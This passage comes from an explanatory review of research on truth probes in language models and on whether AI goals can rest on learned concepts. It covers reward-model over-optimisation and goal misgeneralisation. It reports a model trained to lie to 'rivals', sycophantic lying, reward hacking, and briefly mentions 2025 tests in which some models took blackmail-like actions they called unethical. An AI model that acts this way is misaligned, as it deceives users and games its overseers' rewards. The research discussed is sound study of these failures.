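where g is a general truth direction, q is a direction whose meaning reverses with "not", and a and b are their strengths. In a training set of affirmative sentences, p is always 1, so both directions separate true from false and the probe uses both. If g and q are perpendicular and have length 1, a difference-in-means probe gives a reading proportional to

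t · (a² + p · b²)

For a negated sentence this is t · (a² − b²), which has the wrong sign whenever b is larger than a.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the direction that reverses explained about 0.38 of it and the general one about 0.10. If we use these shares for b² and a², the reading for a true negated sentence is 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28, so the probe classifies it as false. At layer 12 both shares were about 0.33, and in the middle layers the general direction became stronger. The early probes had therefore learned a shortcut, and the model computed something closer to truth a few layers later.

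### A probe that measures the expected answer

A probe meant to detect the truth can also end up detecting the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu (2026) studied this with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The system prompt states that an "access flag" is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for the flag's value. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied to rivals every time.

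With allies, the true value and the expected answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. With rivals they are opposites, and there the probe's AUC, averaged over three training runs, was 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals separated the two values perfectly in the same layer of the same model, so the first probe's low AUC for the truth doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost it.

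The information was therefore still present, although the new probe also had about twice as many training examples. But the prompt had stated the value, so the probe may only have detected a stored copy. There was also little evidence that the model used this direction, since pushing activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

Jayabahu then compared frozen probes, which stay the same in every context, with probes retrained for each context. Most of the apparent change in the model's encoding came from retraining the probes. Across 14 versions of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, the retrained probes' AUC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. In one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the frozen one 0.986, although both scored perfectly on allies.

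Frozen probes can also mislead. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, the score of a frozen probe from the simpler game fell to 0.282, while probes retrained on the new task reached 1.000. Reporting results from both kinds of probe makes either mistake easier to notice.

Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model, can introduce another unwanted cue. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly, and in four of the models they worked about equally well on questions from a different test. But the AUC fell to near chance on paraphrases of the original questions. Fine-tuning also left a strong trace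 in the activations whether the answers were correct or wrong, so a probe might detect that trace instead of dishonesty.

### Truth in unfamiliar wording

When a frozen probe fails on paraphrases, the problem could lie in the probe rather than the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this ambiguity by training and testing new probes on each kind of altered statement. They added typing errors and stray punctuation to statements, negated them, reordered their words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They used the model's perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the wording was. In total, they trained over 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

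On simple statements about cities, animals and similar topics, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.96 with the original wording, but it fell as the wording became less familiar. It also fell this way on three harder tests, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The decline on MMLU was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly in ordinary testing, so a correct answer to the usual wording doesn't show that the underlying representation is robust.

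Larger models did no better on the main measure. With a probe that had hidden layers, Llama 3.1 70B showed the steepest decline and Gemma 3 4B the shallowest. The 70B model's activation vectors have more entries, which give a probe more irrelevant detail to fit, and this could contribute to its steep decline. When Haller and colleagues instead asked the models directly whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers, larger Llama models were slightly more robust.

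The retrained probes make a simple shortcut an unlikely explanation, but the model may still have the concept. The researchers read the activation vector only at the last token. Reordering a sentence puts a different word there, and the model might gather the relevant information at another token. Heavy typing errors can also remove information that a person would need, and the researchers didn't test people for comparison. The effect of translation is harder to explain away, because translation lowered the AUC sharply without making the text less familiar by the perplexity measure. This result contrasts with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares features between languages.

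Negation, however, did almost no harm once the probe with hidden layers had trained on negated statements. Haller and colleagues therefore attributed earlier failures to the probes, which fits the results of Poulis and colleagues. Changes of style may also be less damaging. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register of medical questions, such as from technical to everyday language, left the truth direction largely intact. In the same study, negation and a change of data source did cause failures.

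### General and specific truth directions

Some of the disagreement disappears if a model has several truth directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) proposed in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that some directions work for almost every kind of truth, others for a few kinds, and others for only one. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

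The same probes failed on sycophantic lying. To elicit these lies, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had given a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model changed its answer to agree with the expert. The probes' AUC on these cases was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. But a probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one, including the sycophantic lies, so there was a general direction that probes trained on a narrower set of examples had missed.

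To predict where a probe would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the directions of different probes. Ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to every dimension, even if the activations hardly vary along it. Their version weights the dimensions by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · (w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Two probes with very different directions can measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, weighting each dimension by its variance gives a similarity of 0.998, because the activations barely vary along the dimension on which the probes disagree. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred,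 compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

Training a model to be an assistant also seems to change its truth directions. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. The probes therefore fail on sycophancy partly because of how the models encode truth, even though one direction can still cover all the cases.

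The general direction was also less useful for changing behaviour. In the 8-billion-weight model, pushing activations along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05 on average (about 5% higher odds), while pushing along the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about 7% lower odds). Both effects are small, but they suggest that a direction shared by many contexts can be useful for detecting a concept even if the model doesn't rely on that direction.

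Truth directions also depend on the task. Poulis and colleagues found that adding the instruction "Is the following correct?" to simple statements about cities made the best probe direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements. Difficulty mattered too. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of 0.57 when the list had five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. On arithmetic with several steps, even probes trained on the same task did poorly. An 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to compute (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while it processes the equation, in which case it would have no representation of the equation's truth for a probe to detect.

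### Facts that flip during a conversation

The most dramatic changes appear within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a yes-or-no question with each possible answer in turn and used a probe to score how factual the answer looked from the activations. The margin for a set of questions is

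Σ_q [score(right answer) − score(wrong answer)]

which is positive if the right answers look more factual overall and negative if the wrong ones do.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a control in which a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the margin on basic science questions turned negative, probably because the direction had tracked the expected answer, as in the game of allies and rivals. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to give the same verdict in either case.

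That didn't prevent another reversal when they replayed two conversations, one in which an AI comes to claim that it is conscious, and one about chakras, the energy centres of Indian spiritual traditions, in which the AI ends up describing itself as a god. The margin turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The change was similar but weaker in the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, and there was little change in the 4-billion-weight version.

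Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing. Other experiments make it less likely that its beliefs changed. When two copies of an AI argued for and against being conscious, the margin flipped back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story on the same theme had much less effect.

This is the best evidence in the truth studies that a model encodes a concept differently in a new context. But the probe's training data included opposite day and no long role-play, so some other direction might still encode the truth throughout a conversation. Training the probe on long role-plays as well, with the true answers as labels, would help settle the question.

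Smaller changes occur when a prompt includes relevant background text. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, computed a truth vector for each statement by subtracting the activation vector for a false response from the one for a true response. They did this with and without the background text and measured the angle between the two vectors:

θ = arccos[(v_with · v_without) / (‖v_with‖ · ‖v_without‖)]

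In four models with 3 to 12 billion weights, the vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and much more similar in middle layers. Text that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction more than text that agreed with it.

The angle never reached zero, which Adarsh and colleagues take as a sign that the model keeps distinct representations. This is weak evidence because each vector comes from a single statement, and any two prompts differ in ways unrelated to truth. The angle would be above zero even if the truth direction stayed the same.

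### Singular and plural in GPT-2

If a concept has both a stable part and a part that varies with context, a method could look for the two separately. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, developed such a method, called Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). It needs training examples with two labels, one for the concept and one for the type of context, z. CARE then estimates the probability that the concept is present as

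p = σ(w₀ · h + w_z · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w₀ is a direction shared by all contexts, w_z is a correction for context z at right angles to w₀, and b is a constant. Both directions have length 1. Training fits them together, with an extra term that keeps each correction informative in its own context. If a new input comes from an unknown context, CARE leaves out w_z and relies on the shared direction, with a separate constant.

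Suppose the shared direction w₀ is (1, 0), and the correction is (0, 1) in one context and (0, −1) in another. The full directions are then (1, 1) and (1, −1). An activation vector of (2, 1) gives a reading of 3 in the first context and 1 in the second, while the shared direction alone gives 2.

In one test, Karlekar and colleagues tried to read from layer 10 of GPT-2 whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The context was the type of sentence, either simple, as in "The grandfather", or with a relative clause, as in "The grandfather that the father visits". In the training data, 95% of singular subjects came in simple sentences and 95% of plural ones in sentences with a relative clause. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the clause and ignoring number. The researchers then changed the share of unusual combinations in the test data:

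| Unusual combinations | Sentence type alone | Ordinary probe | CARE, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in training | 95% | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| 50%, no link | 50% | 56.6% | 90.9% |
| 95%, link reversed | 5% | 19.2% | 84.5% |

We can estimate from these figures how each method did on the two kinds of example. If ρ is the share of unusual combinations,

accuracy = (1 − ρ) · (accuracy on usual ones) + ρ · (accuracy on unusual ones)

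The first and last rows imply that the ordinary probe was about 97% accurate on usual combinations and 15% accurate on unusual ones, such as a plural subject in a simple sentence. Those rates would give 56% in the middle row, close to the measured 56.6%. The same calculation for CARE's shared direction gives about 100% on usual combinations and 84% on unusual ones. GPT-2 therefore had a direction for grammatical number that worked in both types of sentence, and the ordinary probe had mostly learned the shortcut.

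Older methods for finding stable features did not help. V-REx, which penalises a probe whose average error differs between contexts, scored 22.3% with the link reversed. This is probably because a probe that detects only the relative clause is right 95% of the time in both types of sentence, so there is no difference to penalise. Learning a shared direction first and adding corrections afterwards also failed. The shared direction scored 13.0%, so fitting the two parts together was important.

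Even in this example, CARE's shared direction is the best at showing whether a subject is plural but poor at changing the verb. After an intervention along it, GPT-2 still gave the original verb form a higher probability than the opposite one. With the link reversed, the original form was 11.2 times as likely. A difference-in-means direction lowered that ratio to 0.31, although as a probe it was right only 6% of the time.

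CARE's gains were also smaller on some other tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers looked for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. When the link between harmfulness and prompt style was reversed, CARE's shared direction scored 44.5% at one layer and 51.5% at another, compared with 33.6% and 37.2% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. On a new dataset of requests to Gemma 2B, the shared direction was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative.

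CARE also provides a possible test of whether a model encodes a concept differently in each context. The swap cost is the accuracy with the right correction minus the accuracy with the correction for another context. It should be zero if the shared direction carries the whole concept, and large if the contexts use conflicting directions. The swap cost followed this pattern when Karlekar and colleagues added artificial concepts of known structure to real GPT-2 activations.

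Collecting more varied examples is a simpler way to find stable directions. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and others in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust results. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also reviews research showing weak transfer between datasets and improvements from joint training. But neither CARE nor a larger collection protects a probe against a context unlike anything in its training data.

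### Concepts that a model has but does not use

A probe can keep working after a change of context even when the model's answers are wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the other half each had one detail altered so that they did not. The model answered yes every time, so it was right 50% of the time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for forms of argument that were absent from the probe's training data.

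Villuri and colleagues traced the problem to the last step. If the model must choose between yes and no, its answer depends on a margin,

m = u · h

where h is the final activation vector and u is the difference between the output weights for the two words. The model says yes if m is above zero. The margins for valid conclusions were usually higher than those for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89, but all of them were positive. Suppose, for example, that valid conclusions have margins around 6 and invalid ones around 4. The model says yes to both, although a threshold of 5 would separate them. After the researchers moved the threshold, using only other forms of argument to choose it, accuracy rose to 81%.

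Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the margins so that the old threshold fell near the middle, and accuracy rose to 82%. Worked examples can therefore greatly improve a model's answers without teaching it the concept, which may partly explain why small changes to a prompt sometimes matter so much.

Comparing the probe with the margin shows what kind of failure has occurred. If both separate the cases well, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe does, the model has the information but doesn't convert it into an answer. If neither does, the information is probably missing. Villuri and colleagues found that neither separated the cases well when the model had to follow an ant through a long series of moves on a grid, with an AUC of 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the margin.

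Most of the supposedly hidden knowledge in the logic task could be read from the margin without a probe. The probe's advantage shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion weights. Other studies report larger gaps. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that, in five models, a linear probe often chose the right option more reliably than the model did. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a model that could rank the correct answer to a question above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

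*Legible Failures* (2026) tested whether information that a probe reads from a model's activations can improve the model's answers. It used tasks where models lose track of which items in the prompt belong together. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers pushed the activations towards the probe's answer, without checking which was correct. Accuracy rose in all eight models. In these cases, the activations contained information that could have produced better answers, and the errors came from how the models used it.

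### Do the results apply to larger models?

Most of these experiments used small models or models with public weights, because researchers need access to a model's activations to train probes on them or change them. CARE's example comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and the largest models in the truth studies had 70 billion. We have no comparable published tests of truth directions in the strongest models of 2026. Truth directions might hold up better in larger models, since the probe on the larger Llama 2 model did better with "smaller than". But in Gemma 3, the factual directions changed more during a conversation in larger models than in smaller ones.

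Google has also tested whether probes on its own models keep working when inputs get longer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that must handle inputs of up to a million tokens. Training a probe on long inputs gave an error rate of 2.38% but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe trained only on short inputs reached 2.53% with a better method of combining the readings from different tokens. A probe on a frontier model can therefore keep working without retraining, at least on longer inputs, if its designers plan for them.

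## Can an AI's goals rest on concepts learned from examples?

Some proposals for safe AI would make a learned concept part of the AI's goal. Designers would use examples to train a network to recognise what people value, instead of writing it down, and would reward the AI for whatever the network classifies as valuable. An error in the concept then does more harm than the same error in an ordinary classifier, because the AI acts on it.

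### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He distrusted laws like those Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots, because laws are always ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that they were rewarded when humans were happy. Hibbard warned against maximising a single number such as average happiness, which might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

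In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that treated this proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face, and whether a superintelligence whose goal was defined by that network would fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard answered in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

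Yudkowsky thought this confused two abilities. Discriminating between two pictures only requires noticing that they differ, which a computer can do by comparing pixels. Classifying them requires deciding which belong together, and the pictures alone don't determine that. He wrote in his first email reply (2006) that a network the size of a galaxy could make the same mistake after the same training. Timing makes this worse, because while the AI is too weak to produce molecular smiley faces, nobody has reason to teach it that they don't count. Once it can produce them, frowns from a few programmers would have little effect compared with the vast number of faces it counts as smiles.

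In a later email from the same exchange (2006), Hibbard agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was the better wording, but thought an AI could learn to do it. He argued that people largely agree about what a human is, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn their classification. He had also given up hard-wiring by then. In his revised 2004 plan, the AI would keep relearning how to recognise happiness, guided by people's agreement.

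### How many concepts fit the examples?

Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) gives the full objection, which starts by counting the possible concepts. A 256 × 256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept either includes or excludes each picture, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

The same count is easier to follow with pictures of 2 × 2 pixels. There are 16 such pictures and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit every label. For each of the six remaining pictures, 32 of those concepts include it and 32 exclude it. If all the concepts that fit are equally likely, the ten labels give no information about the other six pictures.

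A learner can generalise only if its inductive bias favours some of the fitting concepts over others. Suppose the learner gives a concept that takes L bits to describe a weight of 2^(−L). If one of the 64 concepts takes 10 bits and the others take 20 each, the short one receives

1 / (1 + 63 · 2^(−10)) ≈ 94%

of the total weight. The learner is now fairly confident about new pictures, but it is right only if the short concept is the one the teacher had in mind.

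Yudkowsky then argued that a simple bias would often miss what people mean, because their concepts depend on their values. Hibbard doesn't count a molecular smiley face as a smile because he doesn't want an AI to make them, but someone sorting artworks would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile. An AI also cannot learn from labelled examples any consideration that played no part in labelling them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a patient on life support who has severe brain damage. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off the machine is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

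Even a perfect concept of smiling would make a bad goal, since a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard's revision relied on people agreeing that something was happiness. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the AI would then produce whatever it classified as that agreement.

### The tank detector

Yudkowsky retold a story about the US Army to show how a network can learn the wrong concept. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The photographs of tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

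Yudkowsky said that the tank story might not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 that contradict each other. In some, the network separates tanks from forest, and in others it separates American tanks from Russian ones. The misleading clue also varies, from clouds to the time of day to how the film was developed. Some versions have the tanks in sunshine, and others have them under cloud.

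The army did fund research on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Laveen Kanal, who worked on it, remembered it as a success, and the researchers processed their photographs to remove differences in overall brightness. The legend probably grew from a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, suggesting that such a network might have learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the pictures, does come from a real study, but the researchers trained that bad classifier on purpose.

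The principle doesn't depend on the legend. Networks trained on the Waterbirds pictures really did rely on the background.

### What later networks showed about inductive bias

The count of concepts is correct, but it doesn't show which ones networks will learn, because gradient descent on real data strongly favours concepts that generalise. In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that networks would never generalise if training picked at random among all the functions that fit the data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that networks do generalise, even though they can represent arbitrary concepts. Standard vision networks could learn random labels for their training pictures almost perfectly, but when the same networks were trained on the correct labels, they classified most new pictures correctly.

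This counts against Yudkowsky's pessimism about what a network's inductive bias would be, though it doesn't refute his argument that the outcome depends on that bias. He had mocked the idea of training a network on winning and losing chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on positions from ten million games, and it played fast chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Its task was easier than the one Yudkowsky described, because a strong chess program had rated the moves.

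A network's bias also differs from a person's. Adversarial images show that a network can classify ordinary photographs correctly partly by using patterns that no person would count as evidence. Researchers have found both such failures and successes, which complicates the dispute.

Critics of the essay also note that language models get Hibbard's case right. A current model answers no when asked whether covering the galaxy with molecular smiley faces would make people happy. But people have discussed this example online since 2006, so it isn't a new case for a language model. A fairer test would use a moral question that nobody had written about before the model's training ended.

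The success still shows something, because text contains much more information than Hibbard's photographs would have. A photograph of a smile doesn't record why smiles matter, but people often write about false smiles, drugged contentment and the reasons for valuing happiness. A language model therefore has access to many of the considerations that Yudkowsky thought examples would leave out, though not to those that people haven't thought of yet.

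### Knowing what people value and being motivated by it

Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that a model's correct answer about smiley faces shows its knowledge but not its goals. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) tried to sharpen this distinction by separating three questions: whether an AI understands human values, whether its designers have a specification of those values (a function they can use to rate any outcome), and whether the AI is motivated to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

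Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. But he thought they had also expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 had made it look easier. Anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Nate Soares of MIRI had compared a badly specified AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* that keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail like that. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

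Yudkowsky objected in the discussion of Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of, and that the hard part was always shaping what it prefers. His 2008 essay, however, describes the real problem as communicating a category such as "good" that training data cannot fully delineate. The two statements are consistent if designers have to put the concept into the AI's goal before the AI is intelligent enough to work it out, as in Hibbard's plan. Language models weaken that assumption, since they learned many human concepts well before superintelligence. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted this.

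How much it helps is less clear. One commenter observed that "call GPT and ask it what's good" is a short instruction, but so is "dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers", which nobody thinks would solve the problem. Others found the comparison unfair, because a person on the telephone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model built into the AI could follow all of its reasoning. That is an advantage, but the rest of the AI would still have to act on the answer.

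Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Some evidence can come from interventions. When Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's choices between activities changed, so its concepts affect what it chooses as well as what it can describe. But a model that has a concept of wrongdoing may still act against it. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of blackmail and similar behaviour, some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that an action was unethical and then took it.

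Vojta Kovarik, a commenter who sided with Yudkowsky, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but he doubted that this caring was robust. He thought it might not extend correctly to new situations, and might fail when a much more powerful system searched hard for the best way to act on it.

### Why optimisation is a harder test than classification

In ordinary use, a classifier receives whatever inputs happen to come up. If an AI uses the classifier as a goal, the inputs come from the AI's search for high scores. That search will favour outcomes that the classifier rates too highly, because an overrated outcome can score higher than one that is really good.

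Suppose a network scores plans and never gives an ordinary plan more than 5. One plan in 10,000 is harmful but exploits an error and scores 10. On randomly chosen plans, the network makes a serious mistake only 0.01% of the time. An AI that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful one. If it considers 100,000, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

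and it will choose that plan because it has the highest score. The concept is equally accurate in both cases. A more capable search makes the result worse. The search that produces adversarial images works in the same way, except that here nobody is trying to fool the network.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in 2022 that neural networks might learn human values as well as they learn human faces. Faces are also complicated, yet networks that generate them don't leave out the nose. The usual answer is that these networks produce typical faces, while a search for the image that a classifier rates as most face-like can produce something strange, even if the classifier is good at recognising photographs.

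This suggests keeping an AI close to behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. But then it cannot do much that people have not already done, and many hopes for advanced AI depend on new plans.

### What happens when training pushes against a reward model

Companies already train chat assistants in a way that resembles Hibbard's proposal. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Companies then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

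Measuring how far this can go would require people to judge huge numbers of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that expense by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, and then optimised answers to score highly on the proxies.

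They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to earn more reward. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved:

D_KL = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before optimisation and π(y) is its probability afterwards. For best-of-n sampling, this distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

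With d for the square root of the distance, the gold score followed a simple curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the true reward first rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a reward of 1 with about 150 answers. The reward falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

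Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with a proxy score of s, the average true reward is

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward, so the true reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never declines. Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise must have a different distribution or that something besides noise was involved. Systematic errors in the proxy would fit this conclusion, because stronger optimisation would move the answers towards cases where the proxy's concept of a good answer is wrong.

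Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model only had the same effect as stopping optimisation earlier. The gold model is also a network, so the study shows how one network's learned concept fails to match another's. People might disagree with the proxies in different cases than the gold model does.

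### Later work on over-optimisation

The problem also occurs in some newer methods, which adjust the language model directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

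More human feedback helps, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the permitted distance from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. If pM grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the limit set by the data rises only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. Optimising beyond the point that the data can support brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

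The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this shape accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results. The close fit is surprising because the simplified model contains no concepts. It treats the reward of every answer as independent, so comparisons give no information about answers that were not in them, whereas real reward models generalise to new answers. The fit suggests that returns still grow slowly when reward models generalise, but a curve with adjustable constants can't show how those models represent a good answer.

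*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an older case from OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team optimised a GPT model too strongly for positive sentiment. The model steered its text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt.

The first reward model had learned a shortcut, since apologising doesn't make an answer good. But the sentiment model may have had a reasonable concept, since weddings are happy occasions. The mistake there was to make positive sentiment the whole goal. The wedding parties are the closest real counterpart to Yudkowsky's smiling faces, and they support his point that even a correct concept can be the wrong thing to maximise.

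Hibbard's revised plan, in which the AI keeps learning from people's reactions, also has a modern counterpart. Developers can collect new judgements on the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Retraining also works only while people can recognise bad answers.

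### An agent that ran past the coin

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training reward is exactly right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2021 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent could still avoid enemies and jump over obstacles, but it was not pursuing the intended goal. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

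CoinRun reproduces the problem in the tank story under controlled conditions. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level. A person who had played only those levels, without instructions, could not have been sure which goal the designers intended either. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in even a small share of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. The failure was therefore due more to the examples than to an inability to learn the concept of a coin.

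Behaviour alone doesn't show whether such an agent lacks the concept. Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always near the top-right corner. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside one of these agents and found 11 channels, or groups of units, that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly redirect the agent by editing those channels. The agent therefore had a representation of the cheese that affected its route, but it also tended to head for the corner. A concept can pass the tests of detection and use even when the agent also pursues something else.

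### Narrow training that generalised too widely

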